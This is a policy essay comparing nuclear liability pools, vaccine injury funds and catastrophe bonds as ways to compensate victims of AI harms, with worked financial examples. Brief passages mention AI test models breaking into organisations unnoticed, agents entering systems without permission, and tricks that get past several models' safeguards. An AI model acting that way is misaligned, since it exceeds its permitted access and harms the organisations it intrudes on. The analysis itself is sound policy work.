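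The United States has tried to make today's polluters pay in advance. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and a 1982 law set up a fund to bury it. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025* states that those who produce the waste pay into the fund so that they bear the cost of disposal. The government promised to start taking the waste in 1998 but still has nowhere to put it. The department estimated that breaking this promise would likely cost between $37.6 billion and $44.5 billion, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) at Columbia University. After the industry sued, the courts ordered the department to stop charging the fee, which it did in 2014. The fund holds about $52 billion.

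The Obama administration suspended work on the planned nuclear waste burial site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which is still the only site the law allows, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A government commission recommended choosing future sites with local consent, and in January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to volunteer. Requiring consent would be fairer to the people who live near a site now, but they can't consent for whoever lives there in a thousand years.

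Later generations are still better off with the waste and $52 billion than with the waste alone. A similar fund for AI could help them treat a disease left in circulation by an AI-assisted attack, though money can't remedy extinction. It would be harder to set up, because we know which reactors produced the waste and engineers can estimate the cost of burying it, but nobody can say which AI model will cause harm in 2126, or how much. Governments would also have to go a century without spending the fund on something else. Over that time, $52 billion would grow to $1 trillion at 3% a year above inflation, but to only about $141 billion at 1%.

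## Could developers share the losses as nuclear operators do?

American electricity companies faced a similar problem in the 1950s. A serious reactor accident could do more damage than any of them could pay for, and no insurer would cover all of it, so they were unwilling to build reactors. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which was later amended to make nuclear operators pay for one another's accidents, up to a limit. Several writers want frontier developers to share losses in a similar way.

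### Where the money would come from

The first $500 million would come from private insurance, which operators have to buy for each site. The policies are written by American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that share the risk. The average annual premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

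If the damage to the public exceeds $500 million, all the operators pay. Each owes up to about $158 million for every reactor it has in the scheme, even if the accident happened on the other side of the country. These payments are retrospective premiums, which members of a pool owe only after an accident. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the total for one accident is

95 × $158 million + $500 million = $15.5 billion

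Published figures are often closer to $16 billion, because a court can add up to 5% to the retrospective premiums if the claims are too large. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) includes this surcharge and gives a total of $16.3 billion. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* gives $16.1 billion, which matches the same calculation for the 94 reactors now operating. The pool also includes a 95th reactor, San Onofre 1 in California, which has closed.

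Nobody has set this $15 billion aside. Operators would have to raise it after the accident, and none has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the full $158 million per reactor would take seven annual payments. The annual limit protects operators from bankruptcy, but some victims might wait six years for their money.

Congress would decide what to do about any further damage. Trout and colleagues describe the government as covering a third layer, which is a slight overstatement. The Act commits Congress to reviewing the accident and considering more relief, but it doesn't specify where the money would come from.

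### One payer, up to a limit

A reactor contains parts from many suppliers, and after an accident each could blame the others. The Price-Anderson Act avoids most of these disputes through channelling, a rule that directs all claims for an accident to one party. The operator's cover pays no matter who is legally responsible. A single federal court hears the cases, and after a severe release the operator must give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Ordinary American insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents, so one accident can't produce claims on thousands of them at once.

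With channelling, the owner of the cold-storage warehouse would know from the first morning whom to ask for its $50 million.

In return, operators' total liability to victims is capped at $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with the surcharge.

The operators insure their own property separately through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. Since the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and NEIL is the only company that provides it.

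Trout (2024) explains in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that NEIL's members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects its own plants. When one utility's managers ignored its warnings, the institute raised them with the utility's board and the government regulator, and the two top executives lost their jobs.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

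In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurers' staff arrived the next day, and by 2 April they had advanced money to 2,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society, the insurers paid about $1.2 million for evacuation costs and $92,000 for lost wages. A 1981 settlement added $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund.

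The last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended in 2003. Payments came to about $71 million, of which some $28 million went to expenses rather than victims. All of it came from the first layer, which was then $140 million. The case is good evidence that a pool can pay small claims quickly. But no American accident has ever made the operators pay retrospective premiums, so nobody knows how well those would work for larger claims.

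When three reactors at Fukushima released radioactive material in 2011, Japanese law set no cap on the liability of the operator, Tokyo Electric Power, which had to answer for all the damage whether or not it had been careless. But the law required it to have only 120 billion yen of cover, then about $1.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service, citing press reports, puts the damage to the public at more than $90 billion, and the American Nuclear Society gives a figure of over $200 billion for the accident.

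Tokyo Electric couldn't pay for the Fukushima accident, so the Japanese government set up a fund, backed by government bonds, to give it the money. The state took control of the company in 2012. Tokyo Electric and the country's other nuclear operators are repaying the money over decades. The other operators are therefore sharing the cost of a rival's accident, under a law that Japan's parliament passed only after the accident happened.

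The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half of the $90 billion. Tokyo Electric couldn't afford to pay the whole amount, but victims had a legal claim to all of it because the company's liability was unlimited. American victims would have no such claim to the other $42 billion and would have to ask Congress for it.

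### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it saves operators the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims get a reliable source of money, at little cost to taxpayers. The American Nuclear Society, which favours the Act, cites official estimates that an accident could cost between $6 billion and $57 billion outside the plant. The highest estimate is about $40 billion above the $16.3 billion limit.

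The cap's value to an operator depends on how likely such an accident is. If the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 a year for each reactor, the cap removes an expected loss of about $40,000 a year. At 1 in 10,000, it removes about $4 million, almost four times the price of the first layer of insurance. But many operators would go bankrupt before paying an extra $40 billion, so they would avoid part of this loss even without the cap. The Act also makes every other operator contribute, which ordinary law would not. Victims of a large accident are therefore probably better off with the scheme, even though the cap is a subsidy.

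This defence works less well for AI. Anthropic has roughly $130 billion on hand, so a $16 billion cap would excuse it from paying for damage it could easily afford.

### A higher cap for AI

Trout's 2024 proposal would make developers liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have caused one. Their liability would be strict and also exclusive, meaning that victims could claim only against the developer. It would be capped well above what developers could be expected to pay themselves, and they would have to buy insurance. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also argues for strict liability in its model bill. It reasons that victims can't prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence.

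Exclusive liability could make the freight company careless about supervising its agent. Trout answers that developers can usually prevent these accidents more cheaply than the freight company can, especially as models need less supervision. Under such rules, the developer could also normally recover money from the freight company afterwards, so the victim would have only one defendant to sue and the freight company would still be held responsible.

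Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, but the invented trillion-dollar accident, with its 0.1% chance each year, suggests that it sometimes would. A safeguard that halves that chance would reduce the expected losses of a developer and its insurer by $100 million a year under a $200 billion cap and by $150 million under a $300 billion cap. A safeguard that costs $120 million a year would therefore be worth buying only under the higher cap.

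### Three tiers

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for developers, then an industry-run pool, and finally federal reinsurance, under which the government takes over part of the insurers' risk. This resembles Price-Anderson, but the pools cover different losses. Nuclear operators share the cost of large accidents, whereas Stetler's pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe and leave catastrophes to the federal government.

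A government promise to cover losses would make premiums more predictable and guarantee victims a payer with a lot of money. But unless the government charged developers properly for that promise, they would have less at stake in a disaster than in a pool like the one nuclear operators have.

Even the first tier would be difficult to insure. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $50 million per customer. A first tier of $500 million, as in the nuclear scheme, would require ten times that.

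### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that a developer pay for a catastrophe it causes until its money runs out, and that its rivals be required to cover the rest. The proposal follows the American system in which surviving insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer.

Suppose an accident costs $230 billion and the developer at fault can pay $130 billion. Four rivals owe the remaining $100 billion, split in proportion to how risky each is. If a formula gives them risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, they pay $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion.

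Shared liability could make developers much more careful as a group. In the earlier example of a trillion-dollar accident, the $100 million safeguard saved the developer only $65 million a year. If all five developers had $130 billion each and shared liability, they would have $650 billion at stake together, and the safeguard would save them $325 million a year. The four rivals would then have good reason to press for the safeguard, or even help pay for it. After an accident, victims would recover 65% of their losses instead of 13%, though every developer would be bankrupt.

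The formula is a weak point. Friedman suggests measuring riskiness by factors such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI products. These all measure a developer's size, and none would change if the developer bought the safeguard. An inspector's assessment would reward care better, but the companies would argue about it.

Rivals' money could also make each developer less careful, though Friedman points out that being judgment-proof already does. His main safeguard is that the developer at fault pays everything it can first. He concedes that this might destroy a company whose work could prevent further harm, and suggests that the law could instead have rivals pay for losses above a fixed amount, perhaps through a loan that the developer must repay. Rivals are at least better placed than victims to complain about a developer's carelessness before it causes harm.

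### A mutual for developers

Trout and colleagues propose that developers set up a mutual, modeled partly on NEIL, to insure one another against catastrophe. The mutual would also fund safety research and supervise its members. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, who all work for the same AI insurer, also propose a mutual that would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents.

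NEIL is an inexact precedent because it mainly insures the operators' own plants, while the AI mutual's most important job would be to pay outsiders. A nuclear operator that has an accident also loses a reactor worth billions of dollars. An AI developer has less of its own property to protect, because a model still works after it helps someone make a pathogen.

Nuclear operators also lose little by sharing safety information, because many of them sell electricity in different regions. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival might learn how to build a better model. A mutual is still possible. Friedman notes that many large American law firms insure one another while competing for clients, and shipowners have done so since the nineteenth century. A mutual's own staff could inspect the developers without passing one developer's technical secrets to another.

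### Five companies instead of 95 reactors

Suppose five developers agree to share a $100 billion loss equally. Each owes $20 billion. If the developer at fault is bankrupt, the other four owe $25 billion each, which is 25% more. If one of 95 equal members of a pool dropped out, the others would each owe only about 1% more. (The nuclear pool is less diverse than this suggests, since one company can own many reactors. An owner of 20 would owe more than $3 billion.)

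A developer with $130 billion could pay $25 billion, but a smaller one might not be able to. If one of the four surviving developers has only $10 billion, the other three would have to pay the remaining $90 billion, or $30 billion each. Developers could spread the payments over several years, as nuclear operators would. Paying $5 billion five times is much easier than paying $25 billion at once, but victims would wait longer.

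Equal sharing also weakens the incentive to prevent an accident that one developer could have paid for alone. If a $100 billion accident has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a safeguard that halves the risk saves $50 million a year for a developer that bears the whole loss, but only $10 million for a developer in an equal pool of five. Friedman's rule that the developer at fault pays first avoids this, and so would premiums based on how careful each member is.

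Having so few members has some advantages. Five companies can watch one another more easily than 95 could, and an insurer could afford to keep specialists at each of them. But the companies could also agree to overlook one another's faults, or write standards that keep a sixth company out of the market. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law so that the companies can cooperate on safety, but Congress would have to draft it narrowly.

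### How models differ from reactors

The calculations so far assume that only one developer is at fault. Reactors at different sites rarely fail together, but developers use similar methods, and a trick that gets past one model's safeguards sometimes works on others. An attacker could also use several companies' models. If three of the five developers were at fault and went bankrupt, the remaining two would owe $50 billion each.

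The surviving developers might also lose their income just when they had to pay. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of operators that were contributing to the compensation. Governments might similarly make developers withdraw every model that resembled the one that caused the accident. Collecting money in advance would help. If five developers each paid in $2 billion a year, the fund would hold $100 billion after ten years, ignoring interest. But if the accident happened after two years, it would hold only $20 billion.

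*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares ways to insure failures of a shared model and considers mutual pools most plausible for businesses with similar AI risks. Members could cover their routine losses together and buy reinsurance for the larger ones. But if the hospitals in a pool all use the same model, they could all need money on the same day. In a pool of developers, by contrast, those whose models still work can pay.

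Open-weight models create a different difficulty because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download, change and run a copy. A reactor has a licensed operator, but several people may have changed or passed on a dangerous copy of a model. The original developer can't recall it, may have earned nothing from it, and may have too little money to pay damages.

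A law could require developers to pay a contribution before releasing a model. It could spare universities and small companies by applying only to models that take a very large amount of computing power to train. The law would still charge a developer for what strangers do to its model, but the developer knows before publishing the weights that it can't take them back.

Foreign developers could refuse to pay retrospective premiums if they have no American assets to seize, but governments can use market access as leverage. CSIS gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at almost any major terminal. In 2012 the United States and Europe kept most tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off that insurance. Congress could require any developer that sells in the United States to join the pool, but this would not stop someone abroad from releasing a free model.

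International nuclear agreements add a little money across borders. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, other countries and the United States would together provide up to about $57 million more for an American accident. Tran describes a larger system under the Paris Convention, which mostly covers western Europe and requires at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states jointly. That total of €1.5 billion would be a modest start for AI.

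Any of these schemes would also need to define an AI catastrophe. A reactor meltdown is easy to recognise, but Tran expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident, and lawyers could spend years arguing over whether an accident "easily could have" become a catastrophe. CSIS wants Congress to specify the kind of failure, the size of the loss and the official who certifies it. As a warning, it cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over roughly $1.4 billion of damage from a 2017 cyberattack that the insurers called an act of war. The two sides settled in January 2024.

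### What a state backstop does to incentives

A backstop is a promise by the state to cover losses above a set amount. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created one for terrorism. Insurers have to offer terrorism cover to businesses. Once the industry's losses from an attack pass $200 million, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums for the previous year. The programme doesn't cover losses beyond $100 billion a year. The government charges insurers nothing in advance, though it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policies.

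An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in losses, for example, would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The government would pay the other $800 million. If better barriers around a customer's building had reduced the damage by $100 million, the insurer would have saved only $20 million, so it has a fifth of the usual financial incentive to offer a discount for them. The later surcharge doesn't fix this, because careful and careless customers both pay it.

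The programme brought insurers back into the market, but Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. Under an AI version on the same terms, insurers would have much less reason to inspect developers' safeguards.

CSIS therefore prefers to cover AI losses in the same order as nuclear losses, with roughly $500 million of private cover first, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and federal money only above that. It wants Congress to prepare the federal backstop now but introduce it in stages, once there are better data on AI losses. CSIS also recommends licensing private verifiers of AI systems, and the research was funded by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such verification.

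CSIS adds that if private insurance is sufficient, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. CSIS overlooks the charity hazard that such a promise can create. But Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster anyway, so they might as well charge developers for the promise.

Trout proposes charging developers a fee for each large training run, based on the run's risk. The government once charged reactor operators for similar protection, but it based the fees on a plant's maximum power, so running a plant more carefully did not lower its fee. If the government covered the whole trillion-dollar loss, a fair fee would be $1 billion a year. Spending $100 million on the safeguard would halve the chance of the accident and cut the fee by $500 million, so a developer would save money by doing it. In theory,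 the developer would then have as much reason to be careful as if it could pay for the whole loss itself.

The government would need a good estimate of the risk, which Trout proposes to get by surveying experts, including the developers. Under a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents would be paid for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If 30% choose "1 in 1,000" but people expected only 20% to choose it, that answer earns a reward. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinion, so each person can usually expect to earn the most by reporting what they really think. Developers would still want low fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee. These measures don't help if the experts are sincerely mistaken, which is quite possible for an accident that has never happened.

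The fees could also help finance safety research. Under the matching formula Trout recommends, a project that receives $4 million from one developer gets nothing extra, while one that receives $1 million from each of four developers gets another $12 million from the government. The formula favours research that several companies find useful, though companies would have an incentive to trade contributions to each other's preferred projects.

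*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* rates a state backstop highest for capacity among the schemes it compares but lowest for political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests a cheaper step. The American government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and it could ask them to do the same for severe AI accidents. Their first prices would probably be inaccurate, but Congress could see how widely the prices varied before promising to cover anything.

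## Would a fund like those for vaccine injuries suit AI?

Nuclear pools exist to pay for one enormous accident, but AI has so far mostly harmed people and organisations a few at a time. The United States has a fund for vaccine injuries, which also occur a few at a time. It pays people who have been seriously injured, without making them prove that anyone was careless.

### The bargain of 1986

In 1982 a television documentary called *Vaccine Roulette* alleged that routine childhood vaccines were causing seizures and brain damage, and many lawsuits followed. By the mid-1980s the claims came to $3.2 billion, according to the vaccine inventor Paul Offit in KFF Health News' *Inside the High-Stakes Battle Over Vaccine Injury Compensation*. Manufacturers were leaving the business, and Congress feared shortages. In 1986 it created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which gave injured people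 an easier way to get compensation and protected manufacturers from lawsuits.

*The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains how claims are decided. An injured person files a petition against the health secretary, not the manufacturer. One of eight special masters, court officers who work much like judges, decides the case. Petitioners win most easily if their injury is on the Vaccine Injury Table, which covers 16 types of vaccine and sets out how soon after vaccination each injury must appear. For example, if someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a measles vaccine, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise.

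People with other injuries can still win compensation if they show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the harm. They need a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing. They do not have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

The fund covers medical care and lost earnings, and pays $250,000 for a death and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It usually pays the petitioner's lawyer too, even if the claim fails, and the lawyer can't charge the client anything more. The money comes from a vaccine tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, so the tax on a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25.

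In return, nobody can sue a manufacturer for more than $1,000 over a covered vaccine without going through the programme first. A petitioner can then take the award and give up the right to sue, or refuse it and go to court. Petitioners can also leave if they have no decision after 240 days. Even in court, the law generally bars claims over side effects the manufacturer couldn't have avoided.

### Plenty of money, too few special masters

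By 1 August 2026 the programme had compensated 13,310 petitions and dismissed 13,360, at a total cost of about $5.6 billion, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the programme. It has compensated 11,050 of the petitions filed between 2006 and 2024. Manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses in those years, so there were about two compensated injuries per million doses, though HRSA's summary rounds this to one. Some of those injuries probably had other causes, since about 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine was to blame.

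Petitioners won about 85% of cases decided between June 2024 and November 2025, according to *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025). In the 2025 financial year the fund paid 1,037 awards worth $143 million, an average of about $138,000 each. It paid another $64 million to lawyers, 31% of its total spending.

The vaccine program's weak point is speed. Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but HRSA says they take two to three years on average. People filed 62% more petitions in 2025 than in 2015, and the law still allows only eight special masters to decide them. More than 3,400 petitions were waiting in September 2025. But the fund had about $4.6 billion in September 2024, according to *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2024), a government statement of its investments. That is enough to pay 22 years of claims at the 2025 rate, even if the vaccine tax stopped.

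The delays also undermine the bargain with manufacturers. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes a lawyer who filed around 320 petitions, waited, and then withdrew them so that his clients could sue, many of them over Merck's Gardasil vaccine.

### Who writes the table

The health secretary can add injuries to the table or remove them, after a public consultation. Shoulder injuries from badly placed injections were added in 2017. The outgoing Trump administration removed them in January 2021, and the next secretary cancelled the removal.

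Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before he became health secretary, has suggested that the vaccine-injury fund cover autism, although decades of research have found no link between vaccines and autism. KFF Health News cites an estimate that 48,000 children could qualify for about $2 million each. That would total about $96 billion, or 21 times what the fund holds. Insurance Journal's *RFK Allies Petition to Add More Than 300 Injuries* (2026) reports that a group allied with Kennedy petitioned him in March 2026 to add more than 300 injuries to a list of 47. The group argued that a vaccine and an injury were "associated" if the government had commissioned research on whether the vaccine causes the injury. Dorit Reiss, a professor of vaccine law, objected that this would count an injury even if the research found no evidence of a link.

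In January 2026 Kennedy's department stopped recommending several vaccines for all children, including the flu vaccine, and in March a federal court blocked key parts of the changes (The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*). That October he opened a clinic to treat and study people who report health problems after a vaccination.

The table of vaccine injuries was always partly political. Reiss defends including some injuries on weak evidence because the programme is supposed to be generous in cases of doubt, but opponents of vaccines then point to the payments as proof of harm. A table of AI injuries would be partly political too, with developers pressing for a short list and their critics for a long one.

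### Sixty payments

A separate programme for emergencies, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, covers COVID-19 vaccines, and its record is much worse than that of the 1986 programme. By 1 June 2026 people had filed 14,152 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The programme had decided 7,407 of them and paid 60, less than 1% of those decided. It had found another 49 eligible but had not paid them, in a few cases because the person had no expenses it could cover.

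The emergency programme requires "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused the injury. It had no table of presumed injuries for COVID-19 vaccines, though the health department expected to propose one in November 2026, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Claimants have one year to apply, compared with three in the older programme. They cannot go to court and must pay their own lawyers. The office was small. MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024) reports that it had received only 491 claims in its first decade.

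The rules probably don't explain the whole gap between 85% and 1%, because lawyers screen petitions in the older programme and many of the COVID-19 claims may have been weak. But 2,633 claimants missed the deadline and 2,944 didn't supply the medical records. Together they make up 76% of the refusals, and they were refused before anyone weighed the evidence about their injuries.

Deadlines would matter even more for AI. People know when they were vaccinated, but the first organisations that Anthropic's test models broke into hadn't noticed the break-ins. A one-year limit that ran from the day of the break-in could expire before the victim knew about it, so the limit would have to run from the day the victim found out.

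### A fund that crossed borders

In 2021 the World Health Organization set up a no-fault programme for 92 lower-income economies, including Kenya. It covered vaccines from COVAX, the international effort to share COVID-19 vaccines with countries that couldn't buy enough. Donors paid for it through a small levy on each dose. Someone with a serious injury could apply without a lawyer and receive a lump sum based on the severity of the injury and the country's output per person. Anyone who accepted the money gave up the right to sue over the injury.

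Tran sees the programme as a model for harms that are individual, accidental and short-term, partly because it covered people in war zones and in countries with weak courts. It avoided nearly every obstacle that the Kenyan warehouse would face in suing a Californian developer. Eligibility does not guarantee payment, as the American emergency programme shows.

COVAX also had unusual leverage. Manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits before they would ship vaccines, governments badly wanted those vaccines, and rich countries had selfish reasons to help end the pandemic. Nothing comparable is pushing governments towards a fund for AI. But the levy would be easier to collect, because a handful of companies could pay it on behalf of their users worldwide.

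### Does AI deserve the same treatment?

A measles vaccine protects the child who gets it and also babies too young to be vaccinated. American states require several vaccines for school. The usual moral argument for vaccine funds is that if a society presses people to take a small risk partly for everyone else's sake, it seems only fair that everyone should help those who are harmed, even if nobody did anything wrong.

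A fund like those for vaccine injuries suits AI badly. People mostly use chatbots for their own purposes, and the warehouse owner whose medicine spoiled was not taking a risk for the public good. Tran objects that companies develop AI for profit and that their products are not clearly a public good in the way vaccination is. That goes a little too far, since vaccine makers profit too, and a model that helps repair the software in every hospital does a great deal for the public. But repairing that software does not require exposing the warehouse owner to risk.

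This doesn't weaken the victim's claim to be paid. If anything, someone who never chose a risk has a stronger claim than someone who accepted it for a good cause. Whether money can make up for not having been asked is a separate question. But this does change who ought to pay. Nearly everyone benefits from vaccination, so it is reasonable for nearly everyone to pay the tax. With AI, developers and their customers should pay first.

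The protection from lawsuits is even harder to justify. Congress gave it to vaccine makers because they were leaving the market. Frontier developers are racing to release models despite the lawsuits against them, so a government could set up a fund for victims without limiting their right to sue.

Several proposals for AI partly resemble a vaccine-injury fund. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund for damage that no policy covered. Tran cites Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett, who argued in 2021 that AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation in health care. According to Tran, many scholars now support no-fault payment for AI injuries, but far fewer want the state to fund all of it. The main exception is when the government is deeply involved, for instance because it deployed the system.

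### 83 cents

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose a government wanted to raise $1 billion a year from them:

$1 billion / 1.2 billion users = $0.83 per user per year

That is close to the tax on a single-disease vaccine. Free users wouldn't pay it, so the company would have to absorb the cost or pass it on. If one user in 20 subscribed and subscribers paid for everyone, each subscriber would owe about $17 a year.

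In 2025 the vaccine programme spent about $199,000 for each award it made, including lawyers' fees. At that rate, $1 billion would pay for about 5,000 awards a year. The same sum would cover only 20 warehouses of spoiled medicine, which is a good reason to limit what businesses can claim.

A fund like this suits injuries that happen often enough for the yearly income to pay the yearly claims, but a catastrophe would be too rare and too large. The invented trillion-dollar accident, with its 0.1% chance each year, has an expected loss of $1 billion a year, which a yearly charge of 83 cents per user would cover on average. But after ten years the fund would hold $10 billion (ignoring interest and all other claims), or 1% of the loss. To pay for the whole loss when the accident happened, the fund would need $833 from every user at once. It would therefore need a cap on what it pays for any one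 event, with something like a nuclear pool to cover losses above the cap.

A worldwide fund would also have to decide how much to pay for an injury. Suppose it followed COVAX and paid five years of average income for a disabling injury. If average incomes were $60,000 in the United States and $3,000 in Kenya, an American would get $300,000 and a Kenyan $15,000, although users in both countries had paid the same 83 cents. If injuries were equally common in both countries, Kenyan users would be subsidising American victims. To avoid this, the fund would have to vary the levy with income too or make payments more equal. COVAX avoided most of this problem because donors paid and only poorer countries were eligible.

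### Which harms could go on a list?

The vaccine table works because the vaccination is on record and the listed injuries tend to appear soon afterwards. Some AI accidents are like this. A table could list damage to a computer system within, say, seven days of an AI agent entering it without permission. That would cover the warehouse and the companies that Anthropic's test models broke into. The table could also list a patient's injury after a hospital's AI system approved a dose above the drug's stated maximum, or an injury from a machine that an AI system was controlling.

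The fund would need the power to demand records from the system's developer and the business that deployed it. It could also presume that a model was involved whenever a company failed to keep proper logs. There may be no logs at all for open-weight models.

Violence by a chatbot's user is a poor candidate for such a fund. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with delusions would kill 1,000 relatives a year without chatbots and 1,100 with them, and that all the killers use chatbots. Chatbots would be responsible for 100 of the 1,100 deaths, or 9%, but nobody could tell from the table which ones. If the fund paid $250,000 for each death, it would spend $275 million, but only $25 million would go to families whose relative would be alive without chatbots. The proposal to list autism has the same defect and an even weaker basis. A great many children get vaccines and some of them have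 autism, so the two will often occur together by chance.

The estate of Suzanne Adams might do better under the vaccine programme's second route, where petitioners prove the cause in their own case. The estate could use months of her son's conversations with ChatGPT as evidence, and it wouldn't have to show that OpenAI had been negligent. These cases would be slow. When thousands of families claimed that vaccines had caused autism, the court picked a few test cases and still took years to reject them. The average petition filed since 1999 took five and a half years, according to a 2014 government study cited by the Congressional Research Service.

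An engineered disease could go on the list of covered injuries if investigators had traced the strain to an attacker who used a model, but a pandemic would have so many victims that it would empty the fund in days. Other harms have no date or diagnosis to list. If AI gradually makes news less reliable, or a translator's work disappears over five years, no special master could say when the injury happened or how much of it a particular model caused. Those losses need ordinary public policy, such as unemployment benefits.

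### Would developers take less care?

Tran's main objection to public compensation is that it can leave the public bearing the losses while developers keep the profits. Developers would then have less reason to be careful, and governments might compete to regulate them less. Charging developers would mean the public no longer paid, but a charge like the vaccine tax wouldn't give developers more reason to be careful. The tax is the same for every manufacturer, however many people its products injure. If the fund also shields developers from lawsuits, a company that has paid 83 cents per user owes nothing more after an accident.

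Vaccine makers can operate under a flat tax partly because regulators examine every vaccine before it goes on sale. No American law requires a developer to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. Until one does, developers' incentive to be careful depends more on the threat of having to pay for harm, and a flat tax would weaken that threat.

A levy that varies with risk, like the fee that Trout proposes for training runs, would restore some of the incentive to be careful. Suppose two developers have 600 million users each, and the fund charges the careless one $1.25 per user and the careful one 42 cents, which still raises $1 billion. If the careless developer improved enough to qualify for the lower rate, it would save about $500 million a year. New Zealand, which has had no-fault compensation for nearly all kinds of accidents since 1974, already charges employers in dangerous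 industries more.

For common injuries, the fund could set each developer's rate from its past claims, which is simpler than asking experts to guess. But a developer could then lower its rate by keeping worse records, so that fewer accidents can be traced to it. Past claims are also almost no help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

A better safeguard may be to let the fund recover its money. It would pay the warehouse within a few months, then sue the developer or the freight company if either had been careless. The warehouse wouldn't have to wait for the lawsuit to end, and the careless company would still face the full $50 million. The fund could also combine a thousand small claims that no victim would bring alone, such as that of the pharmacist who lost $5,000 of medicine.

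## Could catastrophe bonds carry the risk, and how do the three schemes compare?

Pools and injury funds take money from an industry and its customers, while a catastrophe bond raises it from outside investors. The investors hand over the money in advance and lose some or all of it if a defined disaster occurs. Governments and insurers mostly use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, but some writers want frontier AI developers to issue them too.

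### How a catastrophe bond works

Jamaica's newest hurricane bond is a typical example. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) gives its terms:

1. The sponsor is whoever wants the protection. Here it is the Jamaican government, which wanted $200 million of cover for four years.
2. A separate legal vehicle issues the bond and holds the money, so that the money is safe if the sponsor goes bankrupt. This is usually a company with no other business, but the World Bank does the job for Jamaica.
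3. Investors buy the bond for $200 million. This money is the collateral.
4. The sponsor pays a yearly premium, which reaches the investors as part of the bond's interest, or coupon. Jamaica pays 6.75% of the cover, or $13.5 million a year.
5. The trigger is the event that makes the bond pay out. A grid divides Jamaica and the surrounding waters into 19 boxes, and a storm triggers the bond if it crosses a box while its central air pressure is below that box's threshold. (Stronger storms have lower pressure.)
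6. Jamaica then gets between 30% and 100% of the $200 million, depending on the pressure, and the investors lose that amount. If no storm triggers the bond, they get all their money back at the end.

The expected loss is 2.48% a year, or about $5 million, so Jamaica pays roughly 2.7 times what it can expect back. Catastrophe bonds are expensive partly because every dollar of cover needs a dollar of collateral. An ordinary insurer with $200 million could promise that much to each of several islands far apart, since one hurricane season is unlikely to ruin them all. In return for the higher price, Jamaica knows the money exists, whereas American nuclear operators would have to raise most of theirs after the accident.

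### Late for a pandemic, quick after a hurricane

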